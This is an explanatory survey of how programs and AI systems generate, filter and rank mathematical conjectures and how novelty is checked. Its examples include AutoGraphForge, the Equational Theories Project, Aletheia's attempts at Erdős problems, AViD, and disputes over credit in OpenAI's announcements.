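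The rule can reject a true bound because of a false one. Suppose the program first stores the conjecture α ≤ n/2. Both n/2 and n − μ equal 2 on both graphs in the table, so the program rejects α ≤ n − μ as redundant. But α ≤ n/2 is false, because a star with three rays has four points and α = 3. Once the program adds the star to the table, it removes α ≤ n/2 and can accept α ≤ n − μ, provided it generates that bound again. False bounds have an advantage under this rule because many of them are false by being too sharp. The Dalmatian rule therefore works best with a steady supply of counterexamples.

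### Comparison with known theorems

When the Dalmatian rule rejects a bound as redundant, it has shown redundancy only for the stored objects. If the table contained only paths, for example, δ would always be 1, and n − δ would look no better than n − 1. AutoGraphForge adds a test that covers all graphs. It has a list of 559 known relations between invariants and uses a linear program to check whether some weighted average of known bounds is at least as sharp as the candidate.

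For n − 1, the average needs only one bound, n − δ. The difference between the two is

(n − 1) − (n − δ) = δ − 1

and this is never negative for a connected graph with at least two points. The candidate n − (μ + δ)/2 is the average of n − μ and n − δ. An average can't be smaller than both of its parts, so this candidate is redundant too. In each case the program has a proof that the candidate adds nothing, however many graphs are missing from its table.

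A bound can pass the Dalmatian rule and still follow from known results. For example, α ≤ n − μ follows from two classical relations, Tibor Gallai's identity α + τ = n and the inequality μ ≤ τ, where the vertex-cover number τ is the smallest number of points that together touch every line. Pastorek's filter recognises both relations. A simpler rule, the Morgan heuristic, drops a bound for a narrow class of graphs when the same bound also seems to hold for a wider class.

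| AutoGraphForge step | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors of the five separate runs | – | 8,281 |
| Test on counterexamples from the other runs | 1,413 | 6,868 |
| Removal of duplicates | 346 | 6,522 |

The table starts with conjectures that had already survived refutation within their own run, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate to compare with LeanConjecturer's. Of the 6,522 survivors, 2,677 are inequalities for particular classes of graphs, and 3,845 are conditions, such as a claim that every graph with one property also has another. Reading all 6,522 would take 27 years at 20 conjectures a month, the review capacity in the earlier illustration.

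Pastorek used a program to classify the 100 survivors that are exact on the most graphs. It classed 49 as known results, two as consequences of other survivors and one as having an unnecessary condition. The other 48 may be worth something. These counts are only approximate, because Pastorek also reports that the novelty filter flagged just 33 of all 6,522 survivors as known. The 100 are also not a random sample, so the proportions among the rest could be quite different.

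Some of the surviving conjectures are plainly worthless, such as those stating that a graph whose radius is at most some number is connected, which is true because the radius is defined only for connected graphs. Others are true and apparently absent from the list of known relations, but easy to prove. The annihilation number of a graph is the largest k for which the k smallest degrees add up to no more than the number of lines. The edge-cover number is the smallest number of lines that together touch every point. AutoGraphForge produced the conjecture that the annihilation number of a regular graph is at most its edge-cover number. If each of n points has r lines, there are rn/2 lines, so k can't exceed n/2. Each line touches only two points, so a cover needs at least n/2 lines. Pastorek proved this and a companion result by hand and doesn't claim either is deep.

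An automatic prover might have removed such cases, but as of September 2026 Pastorek had not yet run the proof stage on the surviving conjectures. The two AI provers were set up, and one had passed a trial on two trivial inequalities. Pastorek expects the proof stage to be the hardest, partly because many of the conjectures use invariants missing from the provers' training data.

### How 22 million implications shrank to a fraction of the work

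In the Equational Theories Project, more than 50 contributors determined which of 4,694 laws about magmas imply which others. The project started in September 2024 and reached its main goal in April 2025. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. A law is an equation that has to hold for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The 4,694 laws are all those that use the operation at most four times, with laws that differ only in notation counted once. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws, and about 37% of them are true.

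Contributors proved only 10,657 of the true implications directly. Most of the others follow by transitivity, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The project also used a symmetry in which swapping the operands of every operation in both laws turns one true implication into another, so a single proof often settles two cases.

The largest reduction in work comes from laws that only a one-element magma satisfies. For example, x = y ◇ z makes every element x equal to the same y ◇ z, so there can be only one element. Any equation holds in a one-element magma, so a law of this kind implies every other law on the list. Bolan and colleagues count 1,496 such laws, which gives 1,496 × 4,693 = 7,020,728 true implications, about 86% of all the true ones, from fewer than 1,500 proofs. The headline figure of 22 million is therefore too high as a measure of how much separate mathematics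 the project contains. Not all of these proofs are obvious, and for the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), mathematicians have found proofs only with the help of computers.

Counterexamples also save work, because one magma can refute many implications. If a magma satisfies 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694, none of the 1,000 implies any of the 3,694, which refutes 3,694,000 implications at once. The group tried all 4.3 billion operation tables with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables refute 13,632,566 implications, or 98.4% of the false ones (the paper gives 96.3%, which doesn't match its own totals).

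Five elements allow about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, too many to try. Random samples didn't help much either, because a random table satisfies few laws and so refutes few implications. The contributors had more success with tables that follow a formula. One law that had escaped the small tables is

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

The operation x ◇ y = x + 7y, with remainders on division by 11, satisfies the law. The innermost bracket is x + 7y, the next is 8x + 7y, and the one after that is 8x + 14y, or 8x + 3y after taking remainders. The whole right side is then y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y, which leaves x. So the law doesn't force a magma to have only one element. The smallest larger magma that satisfies it has seven elements. A search through all of the roughly 10²⁸ tables with two to six elements would therefore find no counterexample to the conjecture that the law holds only in a one-element magma.

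At least 820 of the implications hold in every finite magma but fail in an infinite one, so no search of finite magmas could refute them. A typical reason is that a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element can't send two elements to the same place, but on an infinite set it can. For example, halving each whole number and rounding down reaches every whole number, but sends both 2 and 3 to 1. To refute these implications, the contributors had to construct infinite magmas. About two dozen refutations needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

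Lean checked the 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations, and programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million answers. One implication and its mirror image were still open in December 2025 in the version restricted to finite magmas. Contributors had obtained several computer "proofs" of it, all wrong because somebody had put a "for all" in the wrong place when typing the problem into the prover.

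## How can one tell whether a claim is new?

AutoGraphForge's list of 559 known relations covers a tiny part of what mathematicians have published about graphs. One earlier appearance is enough to show that a result is old, though it may be in another field and under another name. A search that finds nothing is only evidence that the result is new, since proving it would mean ruling out every paper, textbook and exam that might contain it.

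### Old answers in unexpected places

The problems that Paul Erdős left behind provide many examples. Write C(n) for the number of ways to choose n objects out of 2n, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20, C(4) = 70 and C(6) = 924. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of these numbers are equal, with no n appearing twice. One such case is

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

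Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), both sides equal 5,544 × C(49). This case belongs to an infinite family, so the answer is no. Two AI systems independently found the family around the start of 2026. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give several more cases. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. Two mathematicians had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Most of the answer to Problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The answer to Problem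 333 follows at once from a theorem that Erdős himself had proved with a co-author before posing it.

Searching for the problem's wording would probably miss all of these. The searcher has to recognise that a remark about something else, or a more general theorem, contains the answer.

### What "open" means in a list of problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he had found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke count 685 open problems among the 1,105 on the site at the end of October 2025. "Open" is a weak label here, because by a rule of thumb that Feng and colleagues quote, it means that at least one professional mathematician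 has searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

That month, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in published papers. He deleted the post, and *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called the episode an embarrassing blunder. Sawhney and Sellke's later account presents the ten as published solutions that the model located, and adds ten other problems for which it found noteworthy partial progress in the literature. Finding these papers was useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-5 could solve an open problem.

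### From 700 problems to four new answers

Feng and colleagues ran the most carefully documented test of this kind. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini Deep Think model, all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a component called the verifier checks whether each one looks correct. Mathematicians then graded the solutions that passed.

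| Step | Left | Why the others dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia attempts every listed problem | 700 | – |
| The verifier judges the response potentially correct | 212 | 488 did not pass the verifier |
| People can give a definite grade | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended |
| The solution is technically correct | 63 | 137 were fundamentally flawed |
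| The solution answers the intended problem | 13 | 50 answered a different question |
| No earlier solution is known | 4 | 9 were already in the literature |

Of the 200 gradable responses the verifier accepted, 63 (31.5%) were correct, but only 2% were new answers to the intended problem. The mathematicians didn't grade the 488 responses it rejected, so the study can't show how many of those were good solutions.

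Five mathematicians graded the original solution to Problem 1051 and disagreed even about whether it was correct. Four accepted a step that the model had justified only by "standard comparison theorems", and the fifth thought the justification too loose. They never resolved the disagreement, and the published paper uses the solution from another run.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Most of the 50 solutions that were correct but beside the point resulted from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. "Convolution", for example, has two common meanings in number theory, and a valid proof about one can have no bearing on a question about the other. To convolve two functions at 6, one can add up products of their values over all ordered pairs of positive whole numbers whose sum is 6, or over all those whose product is 6. If both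 functions always equal 1, the additive version gives 5 and the multiplicative (Dirichlet) version gives 4.

In other cases the listed statement was wrong. Sometimes the website had a copying error or left out a condition, which could make the problem too easy. The website had copied Problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, and Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper.

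Problem 654, one of the four problems with new answers, shows how much a single condition can matter. The question is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half of the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical line, in pairs symmetric about the crossing. Each point is equally far from both members of any pair on the other line, so the n/2 points there give it only n/4 distances. The points on its own line add fewer than n/2. The total is less than 3n/4, so the answer is no.

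But elsewhere Erdős posed the problem with the added condition that no three points lie on a line. This condition rules out Aletheia's example, and Aletheia's separate attempt at this version was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count Problem 654 as only partly solved.

A proof checker would not have helped with any of this, because somebody still has to find out what Erdős meant.

### Why the number of new results kept falling

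Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining problems into four groups.

| Group | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, with an older one found afterwards | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

At one stage the group had counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. None of these reductions came from a mathematical error. Finding out whether solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem took the most time and effort, although the group had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part.

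The last reduction came from Problem 935. A reader, Wouter van Doorn, noticed that the part Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in Problem 367 on the same website. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the run. The paper's revised version of 5 February 2026 therefore lists four new solutions and nine old ones. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives the earlier split of five and eight, so such corrections can be slow to spread.

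Aletheia could not have learned van Doorn's construction in training, because he posted his comment after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its logs also show that it never opened the page. Problem 1089 is more doubtful. The 1981 paper that contains the answer doesn't appear in the logs, but its sequel appears repeatedly. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without knowing or naming the source.

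Dates can rule out some cases of memorisation. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 as a test for AI systems. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, all after the published knowledge cutoff of every model tested. The models can't have memorised these solutions, though they might have seen an older solution that nobody has noticed.

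Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people discovered even the four remaining answers years ago and thought them too minor to publish. They judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although the solution to 1051 led to one after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it. They also say that new work by human mathematicians rarely turns out to be redundant in this way. If they are right that the problems were open because they were obscure rather than difficult, novelty is hardest to check for small results, which are also the easiest for programs to produce in bulk.

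### The public list of AI contributions

Tao set up a public wiki to track what AI systems have contributed to Erdős problems. It classifies entries by kind of contribution, separating solutions that an AI system produced alone from joint work with people, searches that found a published solution, and formalisations of known proofs. For solutions by AI alone, the wiki also distinguishes those with no known predecessor from those for which somebody later found one. This second distinction is needed because people may announce a solution as new before anyone finds a predecessor, as happened with Problem 397.

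*From Solvers to Research* counted the wiki's entries in each category in September 2026, using data up to 30 June. It totals problems and records separately because one problem can have several records. The survey treats the wiki as a register of observed activity. Most failed attempts never reach such a list, so dividing its successes by the number of problems would not give a success rate. For this reason, Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice and published the full count of their failures.

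A new proof of an old theorem is hard to place in any such scheme. An AI solution to Problem 281 turned out to have a predecessor in the literature that used a different argument, and Feng and colleagues still list the AI solution among the novel results. An answer can also be new when its method is not. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain AI solutions to four other problems on their list, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

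The solution to Problem 1196 seems to be new in both respects. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, solved it with ChatGPT in April 2026. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory. The AI solution kept the original formulation, and its strategy surprised specialists.

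### Ten results and "no progress for a decade"

The same distinction between result and method was behind a dispute in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results that an internal version of its Astra model had found, at a cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens, each with a proof formalised in Lean. The original announcement claimed that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

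Experts soon identified more recent work behind two of the ten, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improves the upper bound on how tightly balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but the OpenAI paper presented the argument as its own. The other result settles a long-standing question about groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain rules. A group is "sofic" if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and Astra's proof shows that at least one group is not sofic. The proof's key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

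Miller accused OpenAI of plagiarism and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less critical of the paper on sofic groups. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in it, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

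OpenAI removed the sentence about a decade without progress. By 4 August, its announcement said only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. The announcement's discussion of attribution covers only whether a person or an AI system produced a proof, not what credit earlier papers should get.

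The papers from 2016 and 2019 contradict the claim that there had been no progress on those two problems, but they don't show that the two theorems were already known. The objections reported in Scientific American don't concern the other eight. Whether the missing credit was misconduct depends partly on what the people at OpenAI knew, and Miller and Fournier-Facio give different impressions of that.

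It was also the second such complaint in three months. When OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture in May, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said that a person who knew of those results and didn't credit them would be committing professional malpractice. A Lean certificate can't settle such complaints, because it contains no information about where an idea came from.

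### AViD: an attempt to automate the search

Porto's test for triviality is the first step of a larger program, AViD, which assesses the novelty of each theorem in a mathematics paper. After a language model translates a theorem's statement into Lean, AViD runs up to four steps, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

1. It tries to prove the statement with the six automatic tactics. If one succeeds, the verdict is "trivial" and the process ends.
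2. It looks for a matching theorem in Mathlib with a search engine. If that finds nothing, it runs `exact?`, the tactic that LeanConjecturer uses, for 15 seconds.
3. If Mathlib has a match, it compares the two proofs, to see whether the paper at least has a new proof of a known theorem.
4. If Mathlib has no match, it searches two indexes of published theorems. One holds 9.2 million statements, mainly from the preprint server arXiv, and the other holds 8.07 million from journals since 1826 and from textbooks. The program discards anything later than the paper, and a language model compares the remaining candidates with the statement.

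If the language model judges an earlier theorem equivalent to the statement, AViD labels the statement "known in the literature". If the earlier theorem is more general or more specific, AViD refers the case to a person. If there is no match, AViD labels the statement new.

The proof comparison in step 3 uses the premises of each proof, meaning the lemmas, theorems and definitions that it relies on. AViD first removes basic parts of Lean and anything that already appears in the statement. It then calculates the Jaccard distance:

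distance = 1 − (premises in both proofs / premises in at least one)

For example, Porto compared two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational. One uses divisibility by primes, and the other counts how often 2 divides a number. Together they use 18 premises and share five of them, so the distance between them is 1 − 5/18, or about 0.72. AViD treats proofs as different if the distance is above 0.5, so it classes these as different, as Porto did.

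The measure is much less reliable for short lists of premises. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes are very different, but the Lean versions of both cite the same Mathlib theorem. Together they use two premises and share one, so the distance is 0.5. One more unshared premise would raise it to 0.67 and reverse the classification. The distance compares formalisations, and two different ideas can have nearly the same formalisation.

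Porto tested the steps separately, on small samples.

| Step | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial proof | 24 statements | 22 correct, and two with no clear right answer |
| Mathlib search | 18 well-known theorems | 18 matches, but the program accepts the search engine's first result however poor it is |
| Proof comparison | Five pairs of proofs | All five agree with Porto's judgement |
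| Literature search | Four withdrawn papers | No duplicated result found |

The last test is the closest to real use. Porto studied five papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because the results were already known, along with five comparison papers. AViD could translate seven of the ten statements into Lean, but Porto judged only four of the translations faithful, all from withdrawn papers. AViD did not find the earlier result for any of these four. It also could not run the proof comparison, because it had translated only the statements.

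The main obstacle was that the indexes were incomplete. For 12 withdrawn papers, the authors had named the earlier work that contained their result. Porto searched for each of these works by name and found none of them in either index. Most of the works date from before 1991, when arXiv began. A better measure of similarity would not help in these cases, because a program can't match a theorem that isn't in its index. One of the withdrawn papers contains two results. Hardy and Littlewood had proved one of them around 1928. The search found a source for the other, which the author had never claimed as new.

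The tests also exposed two simple mistakes that other search-based systems could make. AViD at first marked a 2012 paper as a duplicate of a similar 2018 paper, and it matched three papers with their own entries in the index. Porto fixed both problems by filtering by date and excluding the paper being checked.

When AViD finds an equivalent earlier theorem, a person can read the source and confirm that the claim is old. A search without a match shows only that AViD found none in the places it searched. AViD also checks one statement at a time, so it would miss the novelty of a paper that combines known results in a new way, as Astra's proof about sofic groups does.

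Gaps in old literature matter less when the duplicates are recent. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about functions built from polynomials. Families of related counterexamples were circulating within days. All were public immediately, so a program could in principle have compared them. But AViD reads a preprint's date only to the nearest month, so it could not tell which of two results from the same week came first.

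## Can a program judge which conjectures deserve attention?

A conjecture can be dull even if it has survived every counterexample search, has no known short proof and appears nowhere in the literature. Mathematicians often spot dullness quickly, but they can't read thousands of conjectures a month. Researchers have therefore tried to compute interestingness, or how much a statement deserves attention, so that people can read the highest-ranked conjectures first.

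### Measures from the early discovery programs

In 2000 Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh surveyed five discovery programs, including Lenat's Automated Mathematician, Graffiti and Colton's own program HR, and collected the ways in which they estimated interest. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give formulas for five of HR's measures. Typical ones are:

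| Measure | How a program can calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Plausibility | The share of tested cases in which the conjecture holds |
| Surprise | How little the definitions on the two sides of a conjecture have in common |
| Novelty | How few other concepts have exactly the same examples |
| Applicability | The share of known objects that are examples of the concept |
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the definition |
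| Parsimony | 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs |
| Productivity | The share of stored concepts that were built from this one |

HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, starts with a few concepts and builds others with "production rules". From multiplication, one rule gives "x divides y", a second counts the divisors of y, and a third fixes that count at two, which gives the prime numbers. HR also came up with the refactorable numbers, whose number of divisors is itself a divisor. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 3 divides 9. (Mathematicians had described the same numbers in 1990 under another name.)

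When every stored example of one concept is also an example of another, HR conjectures that this always holds. One such conjecture is that every odd refactorable number is a square. It does well on surprise, since the definition of a square doesn't mention counting divisors. It is also true. A refactorable number is divisible by the number of divisors it has, so an odd one must have an odd number of divisors. Only squares do, because the divisors of any other number n pair off, d with n/d.

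HR ranks concepts by a weighted sum of the measures, using weights that the user can set, and develops the highest-scoring concepts first. Here is a small example with equal weights, using the numbers from 1 to 10. The productivity figures are invented.

| Concept | Examples up to 10 | Applicability | Comprehensibility | Productivity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 (3 steps) | 0.40 | 1.13 |
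| Even numbers | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 (2 steps) | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Squares | 1, 4, 9 | 0.30 | 0.50 (2 steps) | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Refactorable numbers | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 (4 steps) | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The primes rank first only because of their productivity. Without it they would rank third, behind the even numbers and the squares. But every concept has a productivity of zero when it is new, which is when the program has to decide whether to develop it.

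### Searching for the scoring function itself

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program search for the whole scoring function, rather than choosing the weights by hand. They first built FERMAT, an environment in the style of HR. It has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover that tries to settle the conjectures. The scoring function is a short Python program that guides the choice of what to develop next.

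The search works like AlphaEvolve's, except that the language model (GPT-4o-mini) rewrites scoring functions and tests each one by running FERMAT with it. The group's method, EvoAbstract, also has the model pick out useful pieces of code every eight rounds and keep them in a library for later functions. FunSearch, an earlier method, has no such library.

The goal of each 60-second run was to rediscover known mathematics. A function earned one point for every item that FERMAT reached from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in an introductory number theory text. A second list had 67 items about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements.

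| Scoring function | Number theory, starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility alone | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 functions | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of the 64 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The searched functions did much better than anything written in advance. The library of code pieces made no clear difference, since EvoAbstract was ahead in one column and behind in the other, and its number theory scores varied a lot between the four runs. Comprehensibility did better alone than with the four other measures added. One of those measures, novelty, may not have had a fair test, because its formula as printed in the paper is the share of stored concepts with the same examples, which is higher for a duplicate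 than for an original.

Even the best average, 24 of 180, is only 13% of the list, and few of the items found were conjectures. The best functions also rated the concept of equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. And the scores come from the same lists that guided the search. A harder test would be to search with the number theory list and then evaluate the winning function on finite fields.

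### HypothesiX and the distance from famous conjectures

Das scores conjectures by comparing them with famous ones. The conjectures come from HypothesiX, a system based on GPT-5, which produced 78 about the distribution of prime numbers. For comparison, Das chose 18 well-known open problems on the same subject and gave each a mark from 1 to 10 on six features:

- equivalent formulations and strong consequences
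- the strength of the axioms and proof methods it seems to need
- known results related to it
- how easily a computer can check individual cases
- results that assume it is true
- links to other hard problems

The score depends on the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m))

where x is the list of marks for one conjecture, m is the average list for the known conjectures, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Dividing by S makes an unusual combination of marks count for more than a usual one.

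Take just two features, consequences and related results, and suppose that both average 6 with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.75. Then S has 4 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere. If a and b are a conjecture's deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes

d² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²)/7

A conjecture with marks of 8 and 8 has a = b = 2, which gives d² = 8/7 and a distance of about 1.07. One with marks of 8 and 4 has a = 2 and b = −2, which gives d² = 8 and a distance of about 2.83. The two are equally far from the average in straight-line distance, but the second combines many consequences with few related results, which is rare among the known conjectures.

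That could mean the conjecture opens up a subject nobody has studied, or that it is nonsense, because a self-contradictory statement implies everything. Das says more generally that a conjecture far from all the known ones is either an important discovery or malformed.

Distance is not a good guide to importance among the 18 famous conjectures either. The Riemann hypothesis, which Das gave full marks on every feature, is farthest from the average (d² = 9.44). But Chowla's conjecture, which Das says is widely regarded as deeper, is closest (1.37) and gets a final score of zero.

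A more basic problem is that nobody has studied new conjectures yet, so most of their features have no value to look up. Das therefore estimates a new conjecture's marks as a weighted average of the marks of the 18 famous conjectures, with more weight on those it resembles. An average of points can't lie farther from the centre than the farthest of them, so no new conjecture can score above 9.44, however original or malformed. Das acknowledges that the method will underrate conjectures unlike any of the 18.

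Das's main example is a conjecture about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. It uses a number Q that is a multiple of 6 and has no repeated prime factor. For each remainder r on division by Q such that neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q, we count the primes up to x with remainder r and those with remainder r + 2, and keep the smaller count. B is the sum of these smaller counts. The conjecture is that there are at most B + 2 pairs of twin primes up to x, for every such Q and every x ≥ 7.

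Das checked this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million, and thinks it is probably true in general. Its estimated d² is 3.70, between those of the twin prime conjecture and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which concerns how evenly primes are spread across remainders.

But the conjecture is false when Q = 2,310, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide Q is 13, so there is nothing to pair it with and B = 0. Yet there are three pairs of twin primes up to 13 (3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13). Das had noted that the constant 2 might be too small to absorb the small primes when Q is large, and proved a weaker version in which the constants depend on Q. The score did not reflect this problem because it depends on what a statement resembles, not on whether it is true. A search for counterexamples, including very small ones, should come before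 this kind of ranking.

### Building a conjecture around a mechanism

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort in while forming each conjecture. It develops the statement together with one or more mechanisms, which are arguments that would prove or refute part of it. For each mechanism, it records what the argument requires, what it establishes and what gap remains.

In one example, two versions of a step in an optimisation algorithm start at the same point but measure distance with slightly different functions. If the first function has curvature of at least μ and the curvatures of the two differ by at most ε, then the distance between the steps' end points is at most ε/μ times the length of the second step. With μ = 2, ε = 0.1 and a second step of length 3, the bound is 0.15. The argument works only if both end points stay inside the region where the curvature bounds hold.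 It doesn't establish that they do, but a second mechanism, such as one that limits the step length, might.

Some of MECA's agents propose mechanisms and adjust the statement, while others look for errors. A judge then decides how much of the statement the accepted mechanisms cover. If they cover too little, the search continues. If they seem to cover everything, the system takes the candidate off the list of open problems and sends it for verification. If part of the argument works but a specific difficulty remains, MECA keeps the candidate, as long as another agent that hasn't seen the mechanisms can't find a quick proof or counterexample.

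Long and colleagues tested MECA in two ways. First, for each of 20 papers from after 2023, they gave it seven earlier papers on the same subject to see how close it could get to the later result. An evaluator gave its best attempts an average of 69 points out of 100, against 48 for a simpler system that drafts a conjecture and revises it five times. Neither system could look up the later papers, but some of them may have been in a language model's training data.

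In the second test, MECA produced 100 new conjectures, and an automatic prover called QED had five hours for each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of those 54 to real technical difficulty and the other ten to defects such as missing assumptions.

This is decent evidence that MECA writes precise statements that a prover can work on. It is weaker evidence for the title's other claim, that the statements are valuable, because neither the prover's results nor the reasons for its failures include a mathematician's opinion of whether a conjecture matters. A list of 100 is at least short enough for mathematicians to read, unlike LeanConjecturer's 3,776.

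### The Flood and Harvest theorem

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flood and Harvest* that, in a simplified model, a system that stopped producing worthless statements altogether would have a serious drawback.

The model has three nested infinite sets of statements. The largest contains every statement that a proof checker accepts. Inside it is the set of valuable statements, and inside that is the literature, the fraction α of valuable statements that people will ever write down. A generator receives the literature one statement at a time and must respond to each with a new statement of its own. It has access to a perfect proof checker and a list of candidates for the valuable set, but the list does not identify the correct one. A "trivium" is a statement that the checker accepts but that is not valuable. The generator's coverage is the fraction of valuable statements that it eventually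 produces if it runs forever.

Li and colleagues prove the main theorem with a small example in which numbers stand for statements. The checker accepts every whole number. The literature is 4, 10, 16, 22 and so on, which is every third even number, so α is 1/3 if all even numbers are valuable. There are two possibilities:

- Only the numbers in the literature are valuable.
- All even numbers are valuable, and the literature has recorded a third of them.

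The generator receives the same numbers and the same answers from the checker in both cases, so it must behave the same way.

Suppose the program is guaranteed to produce only finitely many trivia. In the first case, even numbers outside the literature, such as 2 and 6, are trivia, so it can name only finitely many of them. It must then do the same in the second case, where those numbers are valuable. Beyond these, it can only try to name numbers like 4 and 10 before they appear in the literature, and an opponent can limit it to half of those by choosing the order in which they appear. Its coverage in the second case is therefore at most half of a third, or 1/6.

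If it may produce infinitely many trivia, it can eventually name all the other even numbers. That adds 2/3, for a coverage of 5/6. In general, the best possible coverage is α/2 with finitely many trivia and 1 − α/2 with infinitely many. The difference, 1 − α, is the share of valuable mathematics that nobody has recorded.

The trivia can be rare, however. The generator needs to try a number outside the literature only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which allows at most 1,000 trivia in the first million outputs, or 0.1%. The theorem is therefore no excuse for a system whose output is mostly worthless. But trying these numbers so rarely also slows discovery, since the generator finds at most 1,000 of the unrecorded valuable numbers in those million rounds. Coverage "in the limit" doesn't measure this delay, which would matter a great deal to anyone running a real system.

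Real systems also differ from the model in other ways. They eventually stop, so they produce only finitely many trivia, and the literature isn't designed to make them fail. Value also isn't a fixed yes-or-no property. The exact fractions hold for a specially built family of examples. Li and colleagues describe another family in which the whole valuable set is eventually revealed and a generator can cover all of it without producing any trivia. They say the theorem doesn't measure any deployed system.

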